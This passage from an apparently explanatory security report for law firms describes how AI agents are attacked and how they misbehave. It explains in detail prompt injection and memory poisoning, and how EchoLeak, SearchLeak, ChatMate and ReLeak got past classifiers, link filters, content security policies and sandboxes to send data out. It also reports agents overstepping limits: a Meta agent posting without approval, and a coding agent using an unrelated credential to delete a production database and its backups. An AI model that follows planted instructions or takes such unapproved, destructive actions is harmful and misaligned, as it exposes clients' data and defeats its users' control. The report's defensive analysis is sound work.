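That clause could affect drafts for years, and the lawyers who receive them would never have dealt with the counterparty that wrote the clause. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted files can persist across many queries and sessions. A playbook, which sets out the contract terms a firm or client will accept, is an even better target than a precedent because the agent is supposed to follow it.

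Some assistants also have a memory of saved notes about the user's preferences and earlier work, which the software adds to later conversations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to write to this memory. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in industries that included legal services. The links sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, and some arrived by email. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools generate the links.

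These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. The attack also needs a click, though Microsoft warns that instructions inside a document or email can target memory too. If an attack worked, an associate who summarised an expert-witness agency's blog post in March might find her assistant recommending that agency in an unrelated case in June, with nothing in the June conversation to explain it.

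Chu cites an experiment in which an attacker who could only query an agent got false records into its memory in 98.2 percent of attempts. This figure does not measure how often the saved records later caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another, so there is little basis for comparing how well products resist them.

### Controls on what enters and what stays

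A provenance label records who supplied a passage, when, and whether anyone at the firm approved it. The label has to come from the store's own records, because whoever writes a document can also describe it as trustworthy. Showing the label to the model and asking it to be careful may not help much. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence and planted one passage per question. The share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35 to 61 percent on one set of questions and from 42 to 55 percent on another. They worked mainly with a small Llama 3 model, and a specific label is more useful than a general warning. It is still safer to have the search program use the label, so that it searches only approved precedents when asked about the firm's standard terms.

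Write controls determine what gets that approval. Incoming documents can stay in the matter's own files, and a named person can compare a negotiated agreement with the firm's template before it enters the precedent bank. A filter can also screen documents at that point, but filters vary widely in accuracy. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven specialised injection filters on real contracts. The worst flagged 92 percent of 683 unaltered commercial contracts, and several with fewer false alarms missed nearly all the planted instructions. A large general model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better with a suitable prompt and flagged none of the unaltered contracts. The researchers work for Ivo, which sells contract-review software, and they wrote the attacks themselves. Their test also covers only text that tries to steer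 a review, so it doesn't show whether a filter would catch an ordinary clause with bad terms.

Software can also look for suspicious passages after the search. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested caught 59 of 60 bad answers when the context held one planted passage. It caught none when the context held five, which left little or no genuine text for comparison. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that current defences can fail against adaptive attacks, and that some defences that delete many passages make the system much less useful. Sung and colleagues likewise found that a filter on word overlap could remove passages that copied the whole query, but could also sharply reduce the quality of ordinary searches.

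Citation checks work well against invented authority. The agent names the case and the passage, and a lawyer compares them with the copy held by the court or the publisher. The checks are much less effective against a poisoned precedent, because the citation leads to a real file in the firm's own system that contains those words. Dahal and Xiong also built an attack in which the false answer appears only when the model combines a planted passage with a genuine one. In a deal room, a genuine contract might cap liability at the fees in a schedule while a planted schedule gives the wrong fees, and both citations would pass the check.

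After a firm deletes a poisoned file, its passages may remain in the search index until the software updates the index, and copies may survive in drafts, summaries and saved memories. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also gives security teams search queries for finding links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". To find the work that the file affected, the firm needs a record of which passages went into each answer. It can then test whether a false answer depended on the planted passage by removing the passage and running the question again, as Dahal and Xiong did. Models' answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer is weak evidence, and it is better to run the question several times both with and without the passage.

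A law firm often cannot delete a poisoned file. An opponent's production or a filed exhibit may be evidence that the firm must preserve, and the planted text may become the subject of a sanctions motion. The firm then has to keep the original but exclude it from the agent's search.

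## How can a hijacked agent send information out?

A planted passage can corrupt an answer without any information leaving the firm. To steal a strategy memo, an attacker also needs a way to send it out. A research agent with no tool for sending email or posting messages can usually still leak information, because it can write a web address, and many ordinary programs open web addresses without anyone's approval.

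### A web address can carry data

A web address names a server and can include other details, such as a page name or search terms. Whoever writes the address chooses those details. When a browser requests an image from the server, the server normally logs the whole address, even if the image doesn't exist. Whoever runs the server can then read any private information in the address.

Suppose a document in the matter file instructs the associate's agent to add the client's lowest settlement figure to a web address on the attacker's server and include the result in its answer as an image link. The agent writes the link as a line of text without making a tool call, so software that checks tool calls does not block it. When the associate's browser tries to load the image, it sends the figure to that server. Most software accepts addresses of around 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, and the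 agent can split longer text across several addresses.

ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT described in The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), would work even if a product forbade the model to add anything to an address it finds. The attacker supplies a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space, and ChatGPT opens them unaltered in the order that spells out the secret. A seven-digit settlement figure would take seven requests.

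### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's log

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mailbox, files and Teams chats to answer questions. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered and named the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Fortune (2025) first reported it on 11 June 2025 and called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

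The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. A Microsoft classifier was supposed to stop hostile instructions before they reached the model. The researchers wrote their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and the classifier let the email through.

The victim didn't need to open the email, but did need to ask Copilot a question that would lead its search to retrieve it. The researchers therefore sent one very long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as staff induction and leave of absence. The search software split the email into passages, so many different questions were likely to match at least one of them. An opponent in a lawsuit could choose better headings, since it knows the name of the case, the witnesses and the next deadline.

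When Copilot answered the victim's question, its context held the hostile passage alongside internal files and the earlier conversation. The email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in that context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to use data from inside it. The attacker got only what Copilot had already loaded, which might be a holiday policy or advice to a client.

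The model next had to put that information into an address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual link notation. The researchers used a variant that puts the address on a separate line, and the filter missed it. This also worked for images, which a browser loads without a click.

The remaining control was the web page's content security policy, which limits the domains from which the browser may load images. Microsoft's policy did not allow the attacker's server, but it did allow SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address on request, though the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a similar function in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, Teams forwarded the request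 to the attacker's server, and the private text appeared in the server's log.

The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot left the email out of the sources listed under the answer, so a lawyer who checked them would not have found it.

Microsoft has patched the flaw. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers know, no setting available to a customer's administrator could have prevented the attack. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), proposes several defences, including stronger filters, a stricter content security policy and access rules that depend on where text came from. Under such access rules, an email from a stranger could not cause Copilot to use an internal file. This would help even if the attacker found another way to send information out, whereas repairing the link filter would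 not.

### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis showed that Copilot could again leak information through an image. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the entry point was a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The address of Copilot's search page can include search terms, and Copilot treated those terms as instructions, so an attacker could write a full request into the link and send it by email or chat. Varonis had used the same entry point in Reprompt, its attack on the consumer version of Copilot, disclosed in January. The Hacker News reports that Reprompt also told Copilot to do everything twice, because the safeguard against leaks checked only the first request.

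After the click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralised page code in Copilot's answers only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the clean-up, a timing flaw called a race condition.

The content security policy should still have blocked the request, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a search-by-image function that fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's.

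The demonstration took only an email title, but a title can include a one-time login code or the name of a confidential deal. Taler says the method could also reach calendars, SharePoint documents and other files that Copilot had indexed. SearchLeak gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak in one respect, because the instruction started a search and could specify what to look for. However, the victim had to click a link. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so a mail filter had little reason to block it and many lawyers would have clicked.

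Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything, according to The Next Web. Its severity ratings differ. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave it 6.5, or medium, because the victim has to act. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high, on the assumption that the victim did not have to act, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). Expert Insights attributes a third rating, "critical", to Varonis, but Taler and The Next Web say that Microsoft itself applied that label under a separate system.

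Microsoft's score of 6.5 fits Varonis's description better, because the attack starts with a click. But neither score reflects what a particular mailbox contains, so a law firm shouldn't use the lower one to judge how much the flaw mattered to its clients.

### ChatMate

Copilot can also write and run small programs, for example to build a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the code's effects. The data-security company Rubrik found a way out of the sandbox and called the attack ChatMate. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Fiehler (2026) writes that the attack starts with a Word document containing instructions in white type. When an employee uploaded the document for an ordinary task, Copilot ran the attacker's code.

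The code gained higher privileges inside the sandbox and then exploited a separate flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud to reach the machine underneath. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* identifies that flaw as a path traversal, in which a program uses a specially written file path to get outside the folders it is allowed to use. Unlike the sandbox, the machine underneath had an internet connection, which gave the code a way to send information out.

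In the ChatMate attack, the attacker could type requests into the victim's Copilot session and read the replies, using the victim's access to email and files. In a demonstration lasting about 35 seconds, the researchers told Copilot to transcribe every document containing a password. The victim's screen showed only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. ChatMate's attacker could read one memo and then request the attachments it mentioned, whereas EchoLeak's had to decide in advance what to ask for.

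Rubrik reported the flaw, CVE-2026-32193 (CVSS score 8.8), to Microsoft in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a reward of $48,000. Fiehler calls the attack "relatively easy to do", which is hard to reconcile with a chain that needed a separate flaw in Azure. The more useful finding for a buyer is that data got out even though Copilot's sandbox was offline, so a supplier's assurance about a sandbox also has to cover the machine that runs it.

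### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Aim Security's researchers, who now work for Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to the problem a year after EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers found the attacks by using AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Microsoft's classifier for hostile instructions again failed to stop them. All three attacks started with an email that the victim didn't have to open, but they sent information out by different routes.

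The first flaw to be patched, CVE-2026-78501, used the code sandbox, where Copilot ran a program that sent private data directly to an outside server. Microsoft had documented the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Microsoft patched the flaw on 17 September and rated its severity 8.6.

In CVE-2026-124132, Copilot put a link containing private data into a new document and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background software then opened the link while processing the file, which could happen after the conversation had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The final request did not come from a browser, so the content security policy on Copilot's page had no effect on it. Microsoft released a patch on 11 November.

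CVE-2026-124115 used an image and Bing to send data out, much as SearchLeak had. Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing forwarded it to the attacker's server. Cato reported all three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched this one on 15 November, at least 87 days after learning of it. The dates also mean that Bing could still relay data more than six weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak.

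The three attacks worked independently, so blocking one still left an attacker two ways to send information out. Cato did not demonstrate all three together. When Infosecurity Magazine reported the findings, only the sandbox flaw had a full public record, which made the other two harder for outsiders to assess.

Researchers at Cato, which sells protection for AI systems, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their findings support this for the ways an agent can send data out, because an email could still make Copilot send data through a trusted Microsoft service. The findings don't show whether attacks succeed more or less often than in 2025, because a success rate can't be calculated from three successful attack chains without the number of failed attempts.

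### A false login page in a legal research tool

Vincent AI is a legal research assistant from vLex. In December 2025, *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, by the security company PromptArmor, described how a document could make Vincent show a lawyer a false login page. PromptArmor uploaded a study of case law with white text at the bottom. The hidden text looked like a quotation from a witness about a login system, and it contained code that tells a browser what to display.

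The researchers then asked Vincent to list the direct quotations in the document, and it listed them all, including the false one. The browser treated the code in that quotation as part of Vincent's own page and covered the screen with a fake vLex login page from the attacker's server. If the lawyer typed in a password, the attacker received it.

This attack exploited a fault in the software that displayed Vincent's answer, which should have shown the quoted code as plain text. Vincent answered the question correctly, and even a model trained to ignore every instruction in a document could have repeated the same quotation.

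Vincent's answers could also run code in the reader's browser. In one test, this code displayed the session cookies, small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. An attacker who stole them might have been able to act as the lawyer inside vLex. Because Vincent stored its conversations, the code could run again each time someone opened the chat. PromptArmor lists data theft without a click as a possible result, but says it found no way to run code on vLex's servers or reach other customers' data.

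vLex changed the product in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before publication. PromptArmor also advises firms to limit who can see collections that contain untrusted documents and to ban uploads from unverified sources on the internet. Limiting visibility is practical. The ban would do little for a litigation team, whose most suspect documents come from the opposing side's lawyers.

### Link previews in team chat

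When someone posts a link in Slack or Teams, the service often opens it to build a preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published in February 2026, shows how an attacker can use these previews to steal data. A hostile document leads an agent to add private data to a link in its reply. As soon as the reply appears, the chat service opens the link and sends the data to the attacker's server, without anyone clicking.

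A channel that has no outside guests can therefore still leak information. Suppose the associate asks her agent for a summary in a channel that only her team can read. Even if nobody clicks the link at the end of the summary, the preview request reaches the attacker.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can control through chat apps, was vulnerable to this attack with its default settings on Telegram. PromptArmor also ran a public website where people could test other combinations of agent and app. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the affected platforms. The website's results show that certain combinations fetched previews, but not how common the problem is, because volunteers chose what to test.

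Willison (2024) described this risk in August 2024, drawing on work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, before PromptArmor called it largely unrecognised. Apps that post messages in Slack could already turn off previews for their own links at that time, and OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram. Either setting removes this outlet, along with the preview's title and small picture, though a person can still click the link. PromptArmor would also like chat services to offer the choice channel by channel, so that a firm could keep previews in the channels that no agent uses.

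### Why a list of trusted domains is not enough

A content security policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. In the SearchLeak attack, the browser sent Bing a request that contained the attacker's address. The browser allowed this request because Bing was on the policy's list of permitted servers. When Bing processed the address, its server made a separate request, which Copilot's policy did not restrict.

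The list Ravia published for EchoLeak has 29 different entries, and several cover every site under a domain. To rely on the list, Microsoft would have had to know every function on those sites that fetches a user-supplied address. Such functions are common because they support previews, image searches and embedded content. A new one can turn a listed service into a relay without any change to the list. Bing was on the 2025 list a year before Varonis published SearchLeak.

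A familiar domain can also host an attacker's own pages, since the domain identifies who runs the servers but not who wrote the site. Any organisation can pay for space on SharePoint, and the researchers' first route in EchoLeak used a SharePoint site that they controlled.

Taler advises security teams to treat any listed domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak. That means keeping such services off the list, or listing only servers that do nothing but host fixed files. A stricter product would load no images from addresses the model has written. Legal work would lose little, since research memos seldom need images from the web.

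A law firm cannot make these changes to Copilot's page, because Microsoft controls the policy. The firm can ask the supplier which domains are on the list and which of them forward requests. For sensitive matters, it can also buy a tool that does not load remote images.

### Has anyone used these flaws outside research?

No named source reports a theft through EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate, ReLeak or the Vincent flaw. The evidence that no theft occurred is strongest for EchoLeak, because Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Microsoft runs the servers involved. For ReLeak, Infosecurity Magazine reports only that Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato doesn't run Copilot, so it could easily have missed an attack. The Next Web describes SearchLeak as a proof of concept, and Microsoft had fixed ChatMate before Rubrik described it publicly.

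A firm would have trouble telling from its own records whether data had been stolen this way. In the SearchLeak attack, the firm's network records would show an ordinary visit to Bing. In the ReLeak attack through saved files, the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's servers and never crossed the firm's network. A large campaign would probably have been discovered by now, but a single theft from one firm might have gone unnoticed.

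### Closing each outlet

The controls below follow from how each outlet works. No study has tested them together on a legal agent.

| Outlet | What sends the request | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The reader's browser | Load no images from addresses the model has written |
| Link in an answer | The reader, by clicking | Let the software build links from database records, and show any other address as plain text |
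| Page code in an answer | The reader's browser | Convert the answer to plain text before the browser receives it |
| Link in a chat message | The chat service, for a preview | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| Link in a saved file | Background software in the file store | Remove outside addresses before saving |
| Program in a sandbox | The program itself | Block outgoing traffic from the sandbox and from the machine underneath |
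| Web-browsing tool | The tool's server | Open only addresses that the user typed or approved |
| Email, chat post or sharing link | The agent's own tool call | Restrict recipients, or remove the tool |

In legal research, the control on links must still let lawyers open the cases an agent cites. The model can supply a case's record number, and ordinary software can check that the number exists and build the link to the court or publisher, so that the model cannot write an address of its own.

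Removing outside addresses from saved files can also remove legitimate references, such as a government web page cited in a brief or online terms referred to in a contract. Software can keep such an address as plain text, but this helps only if the file store doesn't turn it back into a link and open it, which the firm or its supplier has to check.

A firm can test most of these outlets with its own web server. It creates a different address for each row of the table, asks the agent to include each one in an answer, a chat message or a saved file, and watches the server's log. If a request arrives without anyone clicking a link, that outlet is open. The firm should leave the test running for several days, because background software may process a file long after the agent has saved it, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the product. This test will not find a relay such as Bing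 or Teams, because the browser would block the firm's address and the log would stay empty. Finding relays requires knowledge of the trusted services, which the supplier is better placed to have.

Restricting recipients is the least complete of these controls, because an email to a permitted address can do harm too.

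## What harm can an agent do with tools it is allowed to use?

Tool misuse occurs when an agent makes a permitted call for the wrong purpose, with the wrong parameters or in a harmful sequence, such as reading a strategy memo and then posting a summary in a channel with outside guests. It can be serious even when the tool works as designed and nothing confidential reaches an outsider. For example, an agent that can email only the client could still give the client the wrong deadline.

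Tool misuse is the second entry in the Top 10 list of risks in AI agents that the software-security organisation OWASP (2025) compiled with input from more than 100 experts. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes tool misuse to "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". An ambiguous instruction can come from the user, so tool misuse can happen without an attacker.

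### An extra call or an altered one

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hijack by the tools they need. A control-flow attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. In a data-flow attack, the user's task already needs every tool the attacker needs, and the attacker succeeds by changing the parameters of authorised calls.

The associate asked her agent to summarise the opponent's motion and email the client a short note. Her task needs U = {fetch a filing, send an email}. Suppose the motion contains an instruction to find the firm's settlement memo and attach it to the note. Then A = {search matter files, send an email}. This is a control-flow attack because the file search is not in U. If the software offers only the tools in U for this request, the model can still write a search call, but the software won't execute it.

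Now suppose the motion includes a notice that the client has a new email address, but the address belongs to the opponent. The agent takes the recipient's address from the most recent document and sends the expected note there. Or suppose the motion gives a response date two weeks too late, and the agent copies it into the note. In both cases A = {send an email}, which is already part of U, so any tool list that lets the agent do its job also lets it send these emails.

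Checking recipients against the matter's contact record would catch the false address but not the false date, because the email with the false date goes to the right person. A firm that keeps its own court calendar would probably still file on time, but the client might be abroad in the week when she has to sign her witness statement. A wrong date is also easier to pass off as a typing error than a paragraph of hidden commands.

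The same attack can change category when the request changes. If the associate had also asked for a comparison with the firm's earlier brief, U would include the file search. Fetching the settlement memo would then add a call but no new tool, so it would be a data-flow attack under He and colleagues' definition. The firm could not remove the search without breaking the task, so it would have to limit which files the search can return.

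Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against prompt injection. The strongest defences stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but they did little when the attack changed a parameter, supplied a false fact for an if-then instruction, or upset a calculation such as finding the lowest of several figures. They could check whether a tool was allowed, but not whether the agent's reasoning behind the call was sound.

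Lawyers' requests often contain such conditions, for example "if they want a hearing, ask the client to keep the date free". The test used only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the differences between the attacks are more useful than the rates themselves. Progent was among the best at stopping the use of unauthorised tools, but with it the agent completed fewer than 30 percent of tasks when nobody was attacking.

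### Parameter poisoning

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often attackers succeed at what they call parameter poisoning, in which the agent takes the expected action but with a parameter the attacker has changed. In one of their examples, an agent making a bank transfer uses an account number that an attacker has supplied elsewhere, even though the protected record of the payee still holds the right one. Law firms know a similar fraud, in which a criminal emails new bank details shortly before a property purchase completes.

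The researchers built 144 pairs of cases in banking, travel, Slack and general office work. In each pair, the agent received the same request twice, once without hostile content and once with it in something the agent would read, such as an email, a review or a payment note. The attacker could know the request and how the tools worked, but could not alter the request, the tools or any protected record. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen value appeared in a call that the agent executed.

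Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 93 percent of the time on Qwen3.6-27B and 58 percent on GPT-4o. The Qwen agent completed 90 percent of its tasks when it was not attacked and 3 percent when it was.

Most existing defences didn't help much. On Qwen, six of the seven left attack success rates between 40 and 79 percent, and on GPT-4o two of them did slightly worse than no defence. With AttriGuard, the rate on Qwen was 74 percent, although He and colleagues reported 0 percent in their tests of four standard attacks. AttriGuard rewrites the retrieved text to sound less like a command, runs the agent's step again and blocks any tool call that no longer appears. The rewriting keeps the facts because the agent needs them. A false account number looks like any other fact, so it probably survives the rewriting and the call goes through.

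The seventh defence, CaMeL, stopped all but one of the 144 attacks on Qwen, but the agent completed only 44 percent of its clean tasks. AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence, checks whether each value came from a source entitled to supply it. It cut the attack success rate to 9 percent and kept clean performance at 83 percent. However, the agent still completed only 27 percent of its tasks under attack, so when the defence blocks an email with a false date, someone may still have to send the client the correct one.

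These figures need some caution because the researchers designed both the test and the defence that did well on it, none of the cases involved legal work, and both models are well behind the GPT-6 Astra model that OpenAI now offers to law firms. A stronger model may be better at noticing that two records disagree, but that won't help if the agent looks for a date only in the opponent's document.

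### Which actions can a firm take back?

Some wrong tool calls are easy to reverse, but others do damage immediately. The table matches six actions with functions that Anthropic listed for Claude in May. The last two columns are inferences from how law firms use these systems.

| Action | Closest listed function | Possible harm | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing an opponent | Drafting replies in Outlook | The other side reads the client's advice | No, it can only ask for deletion |
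| Sharing a folder | Creating or updating content in Box | Outsiders can open a private file | It can remove the file, but not copies already taken |
| Inviting users to a deal room | Inviting users through Datasite | A rival bidder reads the seller's documents | It can withdraw the invitation, but not what the bidder has learned |
| Changing permissions in a review platform | Governing access in Relativity | Someone behind an ethical wall reads the evidence | It can restore the setting, but not the secrecy |
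| Editing a contract | Redlining in Word | The client accepts a worse term | Easily before signature, usually only by agreement afterwards |
| Omitting a document from a chronology | Building chronologies with the litigation plugin | The team overlooks important evidence | Easily, if anyone notices |

In the set-up Anthropic describes, the agent only drafts messages in Outlook, so a lawyer still has to send them and has a chance to notice a wrong recipient. The associate's agent sends the note itself, so a mistake could send legal advice to the opponent and start a dispute over whether the client has lost privilege.

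Anthropic doesn't list a function for sharing a Box folder either, but an attacker may not need one. If the client or a counterparty can already open a folder, an agent that can create files there can copy a private memo into it. Box would allow the copy, because the lawyer has permission to save files there.

A deal-room invitation can expose far more than a single misdirected email can. One tool call may give a new user access to every document open to their group, which in a large sale can be thousands of files. Changes to permissions can also harm a firm without leaking anything. If an agent removed the firm's own reviewers from a platform the week before a document production was due, they could lose days of work.

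In Word, Claude tracks each edit and explains its reasoning. The tracked changes are useful evidence for the reviewing lawyer, but the explanation is less reliable, because a hijacked model would write that too and could describe a change in liability as a tidying of definitions. Anthropic also offers Claude for removing internal comments before a draft goes to the counterparty. The agent can do harm here by missing a comment, such as one that gives the client's lowest acceptable price. The Docusign connector covers agreement workflows from drafting through signature, so an agent that altered a clause may also help move the contract to signature, after which the firm cannot easily restore the original wording.

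Omitting a document is among the hardest errors to find, though it is the easiest to repair. Suppose an agent is building a chronology from an opponent's production, and the cover letter describes one batch of letters as duplicates of another. The agent skips the batch, which contains the only letter showing that the supplier knew in March about a defect. Every entry in the finished chronology is accurate and every citation leads to a real document, so a lawyer who checks them all will find nothing wrong.

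A control on tool calls is little help here, because the agent may have made only ordinary calls to read files. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes attacks that work only through the agent's written answer from its scope. A firm can instead use ordinary software to list every document in the folder and mark those that the chronology doesn't cite. If the folder holds 400 documents and the chronology cites 60, someone would have to look through the other 340. That may be worthwhile for a key witness's correspondence, but probably not for a whole production.

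The litigation plugin also prepares privilege logs, which list the documents a party withholds because they contain legal advice or preparation for the case. An omission from the log may be harder to repair, because if the agent treats the missing document as ordinary evidence, the firm may hand it to the opponent.

### From one agent to the next

A wrong statement becomes harder to recognise once an agent has repeated it in the firm's own work. Suppose a review agent reads the cover letter, accepts the opponent's claim about duplicates and repeats it in a summary, which it saves to the matter file under the associate's name. Later, a drafting agent searches for the firm's notes on the production and finds the summary. Because the claim now appears in an internal document, a rule to be suspicious of the opponent's files no longer applies to it.

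An injected command can spread in the same way if the first agent quotes it. A false fact spreads more easily, because a good summary should repeat the important facts. Chu warns that a compromised sub-agent (one that does part of a job for other agents) can spread malicious aims through a company's whole system because the other agents trust it. The legal example here is an inference from that mechanism and from how products now share work.

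Claude carries context between Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint. Anthropic promotes this as a convenience, because a lawyer doesn't have to explain a redline again when turning it into a cover note, a closing checklist or a board summary. But a wrong price in the redline could then appear in all three documents, and a director who compared them might take their agreement as confirmation of the price. Claude's Projects also keep earlier drafts available in later conversations.

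Products from different suppliers can also pass errors to each other. Claude can send research questions to Harvey through Harvey's connector and use the answers in its own work. If an answer depends on a poisoned precedent, Claude may receive the conclusion without the document that would have raised doubts about it.

A firm can reduce this risk by giving summaries provenance labels too, and treating a summary as untrusted if any of its sources came from outside the firm. In litigation, nearly every useful summary would then count as untrusted. Agents would still have to read these summaries, so the label would mainly help the firm decide what an agent may do after reading one, such as whether it can send an email without a lawyer's approval.

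### When there is no attacker

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

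Meta blamed human error. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, a spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that no user data had been mishandled. A person did make the technical change, but the agent's forum post was also an action, and the engineer had not approved it. Similarly, a law firm's agent might send a client an answer when a lawyer had only asked it to think through the client's question.

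In another case, in April, an agent itself made the damaging call. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, quotes founder Jer Crane's account. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential during a routine task, looked for another and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential only for managing web domains, but it also worked for deleting stored data. The agent used it to delete the live customer database and its backups with a single call.

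Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. The credential's permissions are more useful to examine than that reply, because PocketOS could have restricted them in advance if the hosting company, Railway, offered narrower credentials. Early coverage described a partial recovery with significant gaps, but ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* later reported that Railway had recovered the deleted data.

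Written rules did not prevent the deletion. According to The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation*, Crane concluded that system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, are "advisory, not enforcing". NDTV reports that in February an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a safety director at Meta, even though she had told it to check with her before acting.

More recent complaints concern Meta's Muse agent. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November, Muse's unrequested actions led employees to fear it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. In one example, described in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), Muse sent a reminder to an employee's personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. These are employees'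 reports and fears, and they don't establish what went wrong. A mix-up of that kind would be serious in a law firm, where one lawyer's accounts may hold the secrets of several clients.

Limits on access help in these cases, as they do against a hijacked agent, because they block a forbidden call regardless of why the model made it. A credential that worked only for web domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whether the agent was mistaken or following an attacker's instructions. The incident involved no hostile text, so a filter for such text would have made no difference.

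Delaying an agent's actions can also help. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to those deletions too. A law firm could hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, or make its deal-room invitations take effect the next morning. The associate would then have time to stop a message to the wrong person, if something prompted her to look.

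## What can go wrong in the connectors and credentials?

An agent with connectors to ten services may need a separate credential for each, like the one behind the PocketOS deletion, and the AI supplier often stores these credentials on its own systems. An attacker who steals one, or who controls the tool descriptions that a connector supplies, doesn't need to get the agent to read a document.

### From consent to the first tool call

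Suppose the associate clicks a button to connect her agent to a document store. The agent's software contacts the store's MCP server, which rejects the request because it carries no proof of permission. The reply gives the location of an authorisation server, the system that handles logins for the store. Her browser opens the login page, she logs in, and a consent page lists what the agent will be able to do. Once she approves, the authorisation server returns a one-time code, and the agent's software exchanges it for an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out this sequence, which follows OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons.

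An access token is a string of characters that the software attaches to every later request in place of a password. It carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or writing files. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The software may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, without another consent page.

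The software then fetches the server's list of tools and copies each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted parameters into the model's context. The associate saw the scopes on the consent page, but she probably never saw the descriptions, which can influence every task she gives the agent while the connector is on.

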